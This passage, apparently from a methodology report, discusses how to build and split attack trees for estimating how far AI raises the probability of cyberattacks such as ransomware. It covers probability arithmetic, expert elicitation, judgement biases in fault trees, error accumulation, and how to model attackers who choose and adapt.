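Only AI relevance is a reason to split a step. The other three rules limit splitting, so a team that follows all four will tend to produce a shallow tree. A shallow tree suits a model meant mainly to estimate the effect of AI. But a company deciding how to protect its network might need to separate two techniques that AI helps equally, because they call for different defences.

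### How much can one step change the result?

The fourth rule is based on how probabilities multiply under an AND gate. Raising one step's probability from p to 1 multiplies the probability of the whole attack by 1/p, if the other steps' probabilities stay the same.

| Baseline probability of the step | Largest possible effect on the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 times as likely |
| 0.85 | 1.18 times |
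| 0.60 | 1.67 times |
| 0.30 | 3.3 times |
| 0.10 | 10 times |

The same arithmetic justifies the 85% cut-off for estimating uplift. If a step's baseline probability is above the cut-off, AI can raise the total by at most 18% through that step, whereas it could raise the total tenfold through a step at 0.10. Low baselines also need more careful estimates, because the same absolute error changes the total more. If an expert says 0.15 when the truth is 0.10, the total is 50% too high, but saying 0.90 instead of 0.85 inflates it by only 6%.

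Splitting a step with a high probability is also of little use. If two required parts together succeed with probability 0.95, each must succeed with probability at least 0.95.

The cut-off applies to each step separately, so several exempt steps can together hide a large effect, as the four in the ransomware model could. An analyst who wanted to limit their *combined* effect to 18% could exempt only one of them, because even two steps at 90% leave room for a 23% increase. The baseline may also be wrong. Exfiltration's most likely value is 85%, but its range goes down to 70%, and at that value AI could raise the total by 43%.

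Splitting a step can also wrongly exempt it from uplift estimates. A step at 0.72 is well below the cut-off, so the experts would estimate its uplift. If the analyst splits it into two parts at 0.85 each, both become exempt, and the model omits a possible 38% increase in the step's probability. The analyst should therefore apply the cut-off before splitting.

More fundamentally, the ceiling applies only to increases in a step's probability. A safeguard that halves the probability of any required step halves the probability of the attack, whether the step started at 0.95 or 0.10. High-probability steps therefore matter when comparing defences, even though AI can hardly raise their probability.

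An analyst who wants only the *relative* effect of AI can simplify the tree further. The uplift for the whole attack is the product of the uplifts for the steps:

P(with AI) / P(baseline) = (p₁′ / p₁) × (p₂′ / p₂) × … × (pₙ′ / pₙ)

where pᵢ′ is the probability of step i with AI. A step that AI doesn't affect contributes a factor of 1, so the analyst can combine all such steps into one, or even leave them unestimated. Their probabilities matter only for the absolute risk.

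### Stopping at the data, or looking for the cost

Engineers also have to choose where to stop splitting. The 1981 Fault Tree Handbook calls this level of detail the analysis's *limit of resolution*. For a reactor's water supply, the limit might be the pump. The pump's motor or bearings can fail, but if the failure records are for whole pumps, they already include those failures. The same reasoning supports the SaferAI exception.

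Sometimes an engineer has to split an event further. If two pumps share a power supply, a tree that stops at "pump fails" doesn't show that one fault can stop both. In an attack tree, AI relevance can likewise require a split even where the data would suit a single step. The main difference is that pumps are separate units with their own records. The boundaries between attack steps are much more a matter of choice, so two competent analysts could easily draw them differently.

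In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) choose which steps to examine by the resources they take instead of their probability. Their work at Google DeepMind also supplied the SaferAI team's starting list of attack methods. They divide an attack into seven standard stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker. They consider the time, effort and knowledge each stage takes and how easily an attacker could repeat it against many targets. Their evidence comes from detailed records of real breaches and experts' estimates of the relative resources each stage took in past attacks. According to Murray and colleagues, a stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Rodriguez and colleagues then propose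 tests of how far AI would reduce the resources needed for those stages.

Selecting steps by how much work they take can give very different results from selecting them by how likely they are to succeed. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work (all figures are invented). Research takes 50 days and almost always succeeds, while the break-in takes 5 days and succeeds one time in five. Research is a bottleneck by amount of work, and if AI made it instantaneous, the attackers could make twice as many attempts. The break-in takes 5% of the work, which is below the 10% threshold, but making it certain to succeed would produce five times as many successes.

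Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that AI shows significant potential in reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network), and that evaluators have neglected these phases. The ransomware model doesn't estimate AI's effect on any of these three separately, so a benefit there is easy to overlook.

Murray and colleagues prefer probability to total cost because probability always has an explicit definition, whereas total cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. They consider cost when estimating the number of attempts, and regard the two approaches as complementary. They concede that a model based on cost alone may give a simpler notion of uplift.

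The 10% threshold can't serve as a stopping rule, because its result depends on how finely the analyst has divided the attack. With seven stages, at least one must take a seventh (about 14%) or more of the resources, so there is always a bottleneck. If the analyst splits a stage that takes 16% into two equal parts, each takes 8% and neither is a bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fixing the stages first.

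### The burden on experts

Every split also adds questions for the experts to answer. In the ransomware study, each expert made 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consists of four numbers, so a round requires 200 numbers from each expert, with written reasons. Murray and colleagues use at least two rounds, so nine experts would give at least 3,600 numbers for a single scenario.

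Splitting one step into three techniques adds two factors, so each expert has to make ten more estimates per round. Splitting five steps this way would double the original workload. According to the methodology paper, each model already takes up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the risk in question. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They ran the full process with human experts for only one of their nine scenarios and used simulated experts for the others.

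Leaving steps whole doesn't remove the work, though, because the expert has to do more of it mentally. Suppose that an intruder has to move between machines three times, and succeeds with probability 0.7 the first time and 0.9 each time after that (invented figures). The correct answer for the whole step is

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.57

but an expert who pictures a single move will answer 0.7. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their broad steps make the task harder and may produce poorer estimates, and suggest further decomposition as future work.

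An analyst can limit the experts' work by starting with a coarse tree and splitting only some steps. A sensitivity analysis, which varies one estimate at a time, shows which step's uncertainty most affects the overall estimate. Splitting that step may be worthwhile if it passes the checks above and there is better evidence for its parts than for the whole. Splitting every step to the same depth would take up much of the experts' time on steps that barely affect the result.

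### Initial access for a criminal group and for a state

Initial access shows how the same step can need different treatment for different attackers.

#### A criminal group

The ransomware scenario already specifies that the attackers get in through a weakness in an internet-facing system, and Murray and colleagues keep initial access as a single step with a probability of 60%. Suppose instead that the group of about ten criminals could use any route into the small company.

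AI relevance favours splitting this step because the evidence on AI differs by route. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities, so it is relevant to exploiting a weakness, but neither of the study's benchmarks tests social engineering, such as deceiving an employee by e-mail. In the survey used for the baseline, weaknesses and compromised passwords are about equally common causes of incidents at companies of this size. Both belong in the tree as core techniques, and one further branch can cover the remaining routes. The survey also provides evidence for the estimates, although it covers only successful break-ins. A success rate of 60% is low enough for AI to make a meaningful difference. The analyst should therefore split the step by route, using an OR gate if the group can try several routes.

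We could divide the first route further, into finding a weakness and exploiting it. BountyBench scores these two tasks separately, so AI relevance again favours a split. But the survey describes only the outcome, and doesn't show how many attackers found no weakness and how many found one they couldn't use, so this is a good place to stop.

#### A state attacker

Suppose a leading state's cyber unit wants to get into the network of a large weapons manufacturer. To estimate its probability of success, we first need a time limit, because a state can keep trying for years and the probability may be far lower within a week than within a decade.

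AI relevance favours a split here too, because AI could help with some methods more than others. But the methods are often unknown or highly varied, and for this reason Murray and colleagues prefer to keep initial access whole for state attackers. To see what a split could do, suppose that experts familiar with past operations put the overall probability at 0.90, and that an analyst lists three methods with independent probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 (all invented). The OR gate gives

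1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

To reach 0.90, the tree would need a leak term of about 0.74 for unlisted methods. That is far more than any listed method contributes, so splitting the step into methods would explain very little.

The direct estimate also has a weakness, because experts are more likely to know about a state's successes than its failures, and the known cases leave out operations that nobody has discovered. It still seems the better choice, because the analyst would otherwise have to estimate the unlisted methods with even less evidence. To keep track of AI's separate effects, the analyst can ask the expert for one probability and a written explanation of how AI might help with each kind of method.

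The wording of the scenario has to be as broad as the step it describes. In both of their scenarios of state attacks on infrastructure, Murray and colleagues describe attackers who get in through an undisclosed flaw in remote-access software. An expert who reads this may well estimate the chance of success by that one method, even though the step is meant to cover every method of getting in.

### Fine detail on sparse data

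Several participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling doubted that the available data justify much detail. Jackson and colleagues report that the evidence is often sparse, noisy or biased, and that a finely divided model can then seem more accurate than it is while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Historical records are usually less detailed than the models. A record may show that an incident occurred but not which tools the attackers used, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributed.

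Small errors in the step estimates can change the total more when an attack is split into more steps. If each step in a ten-step attack has a 0.8 probability of success, the attack succeeds with probability 0.11. At 0.7 per step, that falls to 0.03, almost four times lower. In a two-step attack, the same difference changes the total only from 0.64 to 0.49. Few experts could confidently choose between 0.8 and 0.7 for a step they have little evidence about. The comparison is deliberately harsh because it assumes that all ten estimates are wrong in the same direction. Independent errors would partly cancel, but experts who rely on the same few reports may well share their mistakes.

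The participants recommended combining several weak sources of evidence to get at least an order-of-magnitude estimate. That may be enough to decide whether an attack deserves attention, but it is too coarse to detect many of the effects that interest AI developers. In the ransomware model, for example, the AI of October 2025 made success only about 1.6 times as likely. An analyst can sometimes estimate such a ratio more reliably than the two probabilities themselves, because an error in a step that AI doesn't affect cancels out when the two are divided.

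Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models of the same risk, which could differ in detail, and comparing the results. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a decision requires. If a coarse tree and a detailed one rank the safeguards differently, the recommendation depends on how the steps were divided, and the analyst can look for the split that changed the ranking.

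## Does splitting a question improve the estimate?

People often give one probability for an event as a whole and imply a different one when they estimate its parts. The direction of the difference depends largely on the gate. Listing the alternative ways an event could happen (an OR gate) tends to raise its judged probability, while multiplying the probabilities of many required steps (an AND gate) can push the result too low. To tell which estimate is closer to the truth, researchers need questions whose answers they already know.

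### The car that won't start

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that a tree is incomplete. Their top event was a car that fails to start and delays its driver by at least a minute. One group of students saw a tree with six named branches, and two other groups saw trees with three of those six removed. Every tree also had a branch for "all other problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. The students then divided 100 starting failures among the branches on their tree.

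Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, here in per cent:

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Tree without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
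| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Consistent value for "other" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The last row adds the full-tree group's estimates for the missing branches to its estimate for "other". The group in the middle column should have moved 39 percentage points into "other" but moved only about 6, and the group in the right column should have moved 53 but moved only about 15. Most of the missing branches' probability went to the branches that people could see. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although people had no new information about batteries. An analyst who ranks safeguards by such shares would therefore overrate the ones that protect against listed causes.

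A second study replicated the result and found that people who saw a pruned tree also judged a failure to start less likely overall. An omitted branch can therefore lower the estimate for the top event and distort the ranking of its causes.

Expertise helped a little. Slovic and colleagues report that professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, assigned 21.5% to "other" when the value consistent with the full tree was 44.1%. They describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. On their figures, though, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability into "other", while students who saw the same pruned tree moved 16%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so the size of this advantage is very uncertain.

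The "consistent value" comes from the answers of other people who saw more branches, and they may have overrated those branches because they could see them. It is therefore not a measure of the true share of starting failures. The experiment shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the full tree gives the more accurate one.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied how much detail the trees contained. Extra detail had only small effects, but a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. An attack tree that shows two kinds of deceptive e-mail and one kind of software flaw may therefore make e-mail seem more important than it would in a tree with one branch for each.

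Later researchers disputed why people assign too little probability to "other". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), assign them to a branch that is still visible because the categories overlap or are unclear (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the cover story, and separately observed which causes people could generate and how they categorised them. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity made the problem worse when the tree's designers couldn't remove that ambiguity. They attributed none of the underestimate to credibility.

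This matters for the leak term because experts estimating it must make the same kind of judgement as for "all other problems". To address availability, an analyst could ask them to name some unlisted routes before giving a number. To address ambiguity, the analyst could define each listed branch precisely. Warning experts that the list is incomplete probably isn't enough, since the students had that warning.

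### Why unpacking raises a probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some *support*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for A, the judged probability of A rather than B is

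P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

"Homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" describe the same event. The longer description usually has at least as much support, because it may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make familiar ones more prominent. The support for the two parts judged separately may be higher still:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(by acquaintance) + s(by stranger)

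Suppose a detective has three suspects, exactly one of whom is guilty, and each has a support of 1. The phrase "one of the other two" has a support of only 1.5, because neither of the others comes fully to mind. The detective therefore gives each suspect a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4, and the three probabilities add up to 1.2. This pattern, in which the probabilities of the parts add up to more than the probability of the whole, is called *subadditivity*. If the question names the other two suspects, their support rises to 2 and the first suspect's probability falls to a third. In general, unpacking an event raises its judged probability and lowers that of its alternative.

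Professionals show the effect too. Brody and colleagues (2003), in *Auditor Probability Judgments*, gave experienced staff of large international accounting firms information about an audit client. The staff judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was split into four that together meant the same thing. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a survey in which participants assessed two named diagnoses and "other" for each of three medical cases. The probabilities added up to more than 100% in all three cases, and the excess was larger when the researchers split "other" into a longer list. The effect appeared whether people answered in words, numbers or both.

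Unpacking can lower a probability estimate if the analyst lists only unlikely examples, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues found in 1999. Students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than a description that named some unlikely natural causes and left the rest unnamed. The estimate therefore depends on which examples are listed as well as how many. Listing only exotic ways into a network could make a break-in seem less likely than the plain words "gets in" would.

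For an OR gate, some of the apparent excess may be legitimate, because two routes can both work in the same attack. The right comparison is between the expert's answer for the whole step and the result of the OR formula. Suppose an expert gives 0.35 for the whole step, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for three independent routes (invented figures). The formula gives

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50

The expert may have forgotten a route when answering the general question, or may have overestimated each minor route once it was listed separately. We can't tell which happened from the two estimates alone, but records of past attacks can help if they show how often each route was used.

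Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity was weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. So it may help to ask "In how many of 100 such attempts would the attackers get in?" instead of asking for the probability that one attempt succeeds.

The effect can reverse when people read probabilities that somebody else has supplied. In what Karmarkar and Kupor named the Unlikelihood Effect, an outcome seems less likely to people who read the separate, smaller probabilities of the routes that lead to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports follow-up experiments in which a visual display reduced the effect, though much less in one scenario than in another. In the scenario where it helped less, most participants who had read several probabilities were unaware of the total, and excluding those who were unaware made the effect smaller. A report on an attack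 tree should therefore state the total prominently, because readers may not combine the branches.

### When every step must succeed

For AND gates, people tend to err in the other direction when they judge the whole event directly. Maya Bar-Hillel demonstrated this in 1973 with bets on coloured marbles. In one choice, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although

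0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

is slightly worse than 0.50. In another choice, the alternative to the even bet was to draw at least one red marble in seven attempts from a bag that was only 10% red. That has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52, but most people preferred the even bet. Their estimates seem to have stayed too close to the probability of a single draw, which made the series look too likely and the set of alternatives not likely enough.

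An expert who thinks of an attack as a series of fairly easy steps could make the same mistake, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps would correct it. The calculation is certainly better than intuition in the marble experiment because everyone knows the probability of each draw, but an analyst has to estimate the probability of each step in an attack.

A detailed story can also make a conjunction seem more likely than one of its parts. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. Another group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion presumably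 gave the forecasters a reason to expect the suspension. The detail that makes an attack scenario clear enough to estimate could have the same effect, so the analyst should separate background information from events the attackers have to bring about.

#### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that long chains usually mislead in the opposite direction. He calls the error the *multiple stage fallacy*. Someone lists many stages that an outcome must pass through, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a number close to zero. His standard example is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. In August 2015, Silver described six stages that Trump had to survive and suggested a chance of about one half for each:

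0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

or about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

Yudkowsky objects that people don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, so they set the later probabilities too low. This is the problem of conditioning again. A candidate who has won several primaries, for instance, is much more likely to win the next one. He adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 1, and that they forget the outcome could also come about by a route that skips a stage, which is the problem of missing routes. If the six conditional probabilities had been 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 (invented figures), the result would have been about 13%.

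Reluctance to use high probabilities makes the tree's estimate too low, even when it looks like caution. In another invented example, an attack needs ten steps that would each succeed with probability 0.99, but an expert says 0.95 for each to leave room for surprises. The attack succeeds with probability 0.90, but the tree gives 0.60.

There is some evidence for a more general pull towards the middle. When people know little, they may start by treating all the possibilities in a question as equally likely, which gives a probability of 1/2 if the question is whether something will happen and 1/7 if it is which of seven things will happen. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* reports a replication of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiment on this. For a question about the weather, people gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested 1/2 than when it suggested a smaller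 equal share. A question about sport gave the same result on some statistical tests but not others, and a question about business showed no effect. In a separate part of the study, where one wording suggested 5/7 instead of 1/2, the answers again moved towards the value the wording suggested.

An attack step either succeeds or fails, so an expert with little evidence might well start near 1/2. Suppose that five required steps each succeed with probability 0.9, and that an expert goes halfway from the truth to 1/2 on every question (all invented). Each estimate is then 0.7, and the tree gives

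0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

instead of the true 0.59. The same expert would give 0.55 if asked about the whole attack, which is much closer. Under an OR gate with three independent routes at 0.05, the bias works upwards. Each estimate becomes 0.275 and the tree gives 0.62, when the truth is 0.14. Asking more questions repeats the bias more often, and the gate determines its direction.

People compress other quantities too. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which people estimated the annual number of American deaths from 40 causes, after learning the number for motor accidents. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They estimated 183 deaths a year from botulism, which killed about two people, and roughly 7,000 from strokes, which killed about 209,000. Vivid causes such as botulism also come to mind easily, so compression isn't the whole explanation.

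The multiple stage fallacy is a useful warning, but it doesn't refute the chain rule. If the steps and their conditional probabilities are right, so is the product, however low it is. Trump's nomination doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, because events with a probability of 2% sometimes happen. Showing that long chains usually give results that are too low would require a large collection of such forecasts with known outcomes. It is also easy to accuse any chain of the fallacy when one dislikes its result, so a critic should be able to say which step's probability is too low or which route the chain omits.

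This criticism applies only partly to the ransomware model. Murray and colleagues were willing to use high probabilities in their baselines, but it is harder to tell whether their experts fully imagined success at the earlier steps. One possible check is to also ask an expert for the probability that a step *fails* after all earlier steps have succeeded. If the probabilities of success and failure don't add up to 1, the expert probably pictured different attackers when answering the two questions.

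### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have tested whether splitting a question improves accuracy by asking people to estimate quantities that can be looked up. In 1975, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon divided about 150 people into two groups. One group estimated each quantity directly, and the other estimated components that the researchers combined. For example, to estimate how much petrol a country's cars use in a year, someone could estimate the number of cars, the distance each travels and the fuel each uses per kilometre. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially when people knew little about the answer.

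In 1988, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic had some people estimate a quantity unaided and gave others either partial guidance or a complete procedure, which listed the components to estimate and how to combine them. The estimates became more accurate and more consistent as the help became more structured. This result supports using a good decomposition, but it is weaker evidence for decompositions that analysts invent themselves, because the researchers supplied the structure and an analyst may get it wrong.

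In 1994, MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed fifteen problems from two earlier studies to find out when decomposition fails. Decomposition had improved accuracy in the nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not in the other six. They then tested ten problems with 280 people and found the same pattern. When the answer was neither extreme nor very uncertain, decomposition often made the estimates worse. In a 2001 review of this work, MacGregor advised forecasters to use decomposition when uncertainty is high, and to estimate the quantity directly otherwise.

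These results are another reason to split rare or unprecedented attacks more finely than common ones, because a direct estimate for a rare attack could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But the experiments used quantities whose components people knew fairly well, such as how far a car travels in a year. Few people know as much about the steps in an attack that nobody has attempted, so those steps may also be hard to estimate.

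None of these studies tested chains of conditional probabilities with several experts, as in the SaferAI models. The studies' results make it plausible that splitting a question improves the estimate for some attacks, but don't show by how much.

### How errors accumulate

When an analyst multiplies probabilities, the relative errors multiply too. Suppose that each of nine estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. The typical error in the product is then

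2^√9 = 2³ = 8

because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of steps when measured as logarithms. If all nine errors run in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of

2⁹ = 512

Even small errors matter if they all go in the same direction. If each of ten steps is estimated 10% too low, their product is about 35% of the true value (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If all nine baseline estimates in the ransomware model were 10% below the truth, the true success probability would be about 16% instead of 6.4%. With independent errors of about 10%, a ten-step product would typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.4.

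Real errors probably lie between these extremes. For n steps with the same typical error, let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, measured as logarithms. An error factor of f per step then becomes

f^√(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

For nine steps with f = 2, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the typical error from 8 to about 46.

These figures overstate some of the danger for likely steps, because a probability can't exceed 1. An expert can't overestimate a step by a factor of two if its true probability is 0.6, or an attack by more than a factor of 16 if its true probability is 0.064. Underestimates have no similar limit, so the estimate for a chain of likely steps can be too low by a larger factor than it can be too high.

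The formula also shows how good the step estimates must be for splitting to pay off. Suppose that an expert's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten (an invented figure). The table gives the largest typical error per step at which the product is still at least as accurate:

| Number of steps | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
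| 2 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

An expert who can estimate each of nine steps to within a factor of two does better by splitting the question if the errors are independent, but worse if their correlation is 0.3. An analyst usually won't know the correlation, but the calculation shows why splitting has to make the questions easier by enough to offset the errors added by multiplication.

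Multiplying two estimates can give a product with a smaller absolute error but a larger proportional error than either estimate. Suppose an expert estimates two steps at 0.5 each, with a typical error of 0.1, or 20% of the value. The product is 0.25, and if the errors are independent, its typical error is about 0.07, or 28% of the value. Anyone comparing split and whole estimates should therefore decide which kind of error matters. For a rare attack with very large harm, proportional error is usually more relevant, because expected harm is proportional to the probability.

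#### Splitting by circumstance

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed a different way to divide a question in 1988. Instead of splitting an event into steps that must all happen, their method splits it by the circumstances in which it might happen. The probability of event A is then a weighted average over the circumstances B₁ to Bₙ:

P(A) = P(B₁) × P(A | B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(A | Bₙ)

The earlier calculation for a burglary with the alarm on or off had this form. An average can reduce random error in a way that a product can't. Suppose the analyst knows how common each circumstance is, and every conditional estimate has an independent error of typical size e. The typical error in the result is

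e × √(P(B₁)² + … + P(Bₙ)²)

With two equally common circumstances, the error is 0.71e. If one of the two accounts for 90% of cases, the error is 0.91e, so the extra question helps little. With four equally common circumstances, the error falls to 0.5e. The advantage disappears if the conditional questions are much harder than the original one, or if the expert makes the same mistake in all of them. Errors in the weights also add uncertainty.

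Two trees with the same number of estimates can have very different errors. Dividing targets into a few common types may make the estimate more stable, but dividing the attack into more required steps usually adds proportional error. Splitting a step may still be worthwhile if there is better evidence for its parts than for the whole.

#### Ranges that are too narrow

A simulation of the tree depends on the experts' ranges, which are often too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of true values fall outside. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

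According to Slovic and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study also set its ranges with a procedure that experiments had shown to produce a high degree of overconfidence. An official review committee later said it was certain that the study had understated its error bands, but couldn't say by how much.

Multiplication makes the understatement larger. Suppose nine expert estimates are multiplied together, and each is typically wrong by a factor of 2, while the experts' ranges imply a typical error of only 1.4. If the errors are independent, a simulation would give a typical error of a little under a factor of 3 for the whole attack, when the real one would be a factor of 8. Running the simulation more times would only estimate the wrong range more precisely. If the analyst has past questions with known answers, widening the ranges to match the experts' record on those questions would help more.

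### Narrow questions in SaferAI's workshops

In defence of splitting, SaferAI's modellers report that experts in their workshops found narrower questions easier to think about and that groups agreed on them more easily. They also point to three studies, by O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996), which the textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites as evidence that finer questions produce better estimates. They acknowledge that the studies are old and may not apply to models of AI-enabled attacks.

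The experts' reports are useful evidence of how hard the task is, but an easier task doesn't always produce more accurate estimates. Agreement among experts isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. If experts agree on every step and still disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about something outside those answers, such as a missing route or how the steps combine. The analyst chose the tree's structure, so publishing only the step estimates would hide an important disagreement.

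SaferAI replies that experts may disagree about a broad question because each imagines a different attack. Narrow questions help the organisers get everyone to consider the same scenario, so the remaining differences reflect real disagreement about the numbers. This is a good reason to split an ambiguous question, but it doesn't show that everyone should consider the same scenario. The differences between the imagined attacks may reflect real uncertainty about what attackers would do. Averaging answers to the broad question might capture some of that uncertainty, and SaferAI concedes that it hasn't tested this.

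The team is also unsure whether easier questions still help once a model recombines the answers. It would like to collect both detailed and broad estimates and use the broad ones to find unrealistic parts of the decomposition, but it lacked the time and money to get both from experts. A broad estimate can reflect influences that the model omits, such as defenders' reactions to heavy losses, if the expert remembers to consider them.

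SaferAI wants the model to show where the risk comes from as well as estimate the total accurately. Experts who give a single total can explain what they think drives it, but an explicit model makes it easier to see exactly where two of them differ. A detailed tree could therefore be worth building even if asking experts for the total directly gave a slightly more accurate estimate. In that case, the analyst should use the direct estimate for the total and the tree to explain where the risk comes from.

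Asking the same experts for both estimates adds only one question per scenario. They should answer the broad question first, before the listed steps influence what comes to mind. Suppose an expert gives 0.20 for the whole attack and then estimates nine steps that multiply to 0.06 (invented figures). The two answers differ by a factor of 3.3, but raising each step by about 14% on average would remove the difference, and few experts could rule out an error of that size in any one step. The analyst can show the expert both results and ask what the broad answer included that the steps did not. If the expert names a route missing from the tree, the analyst should add a branch for it. If the expert had not realised how quickly nine likely steps multiply to a small number, the expert should lower the broad answer.

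## Can a tree represent an attacker who chooses and adapts?

The experiments on decomposition used quantities that stay the same whatever anyone estimates, such as the petrol a country's cars use in a year. But attackers compare their options and may change their plans when a defence improves or a new tool appears. Some risk analysts conclude that methods devised for machines are wrong for attacks.

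### The objection

The argument has four steps:

1. Components fail without intent. A worn bearing doesn't become more likely to fail because the operator has reinforced a different part.
2. Attackers choose between routes, and generally prefer the one they think will work best.
3. The probability that they take a given route therefore depends on what they know and on what defenders have done.
4. An analyst who fixes that probability in advance can recommend the wrong defence, because the defence itself may change it.

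This argument concerns decisions, and many steps in an attack tree are not decisions. A burglar decides which door to try, but whether the burglar can force it depends on the lock and the burglar's skill. An expert can estimate the chance of success in much the same way that an engineer estimates the chance of a failure. SaferAI's models fix the attacker, the target and the method in each scenario, which removes most decisions from the tree. Decisions still affect the number of attempts, the weights of a CHOICE gate (where the attacker can try only one option), and any total an analyst gets by adding up several scenarios.

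The objection partly applies even to a tree without choices, because attackers also choose when to strike. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success reaches some threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who strikes immediately succeeds half the time. Someone who waits for a chance of at least 0.8 succeeds 90% of the time and strikes on the fifth day on average, though no step has become easier. An AI system that could watch many targets with little effort might make such waiting practical.

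### The bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Its event trees ran from the terrorists' decision to attack, through their choice of target and pathogen, to the consequences. Experts on biological weapons estimated the probabilities, including those of the terrorists' choices.

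DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticises mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data, and the treatment of terrorist behaviour. In a draft from January 2008, the committee wrote that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In other words, the analyst should specify what the attackers want and can do, then calculate which option they would take.

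In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), Parnell, Borio and three other committee members use the attacks of 11 September 2001 to illustrate the problem. They argue that, before the attacks, experts would have given small probabilities to terrorists choosing the World Trade Center as a target and aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk seem insignificant.

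This example proves less than it seems to. If a thousand different plots are equally likely and there is an even chance that one of them happens, each has a probability of only 0.0005. Such low figures are fine as long as the analyst adds them up before judging the total risk. The stronger point is that attackers' choices depend on the consequences. Suppose terrorists have ten options, one of which would kill 10,000 people and the others 100 each (invented figures). If they are equally likely to choose any option, the expected death toll is 1,090. If they want to kill as many people as possible and know which option would do so, it is 10,000.

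The committee proposed three alternatives, all of which calculate the attackers' choices:

- A *decision model* treats the actions of terrorists and the government as decisions, and matters such as whether the terrorists obtain a pathogen as uncertain events.
- A *tri-level model* has three moves. The defender invests in protection that the attacker can see, the attacker chooses the best response, and the defender limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available.
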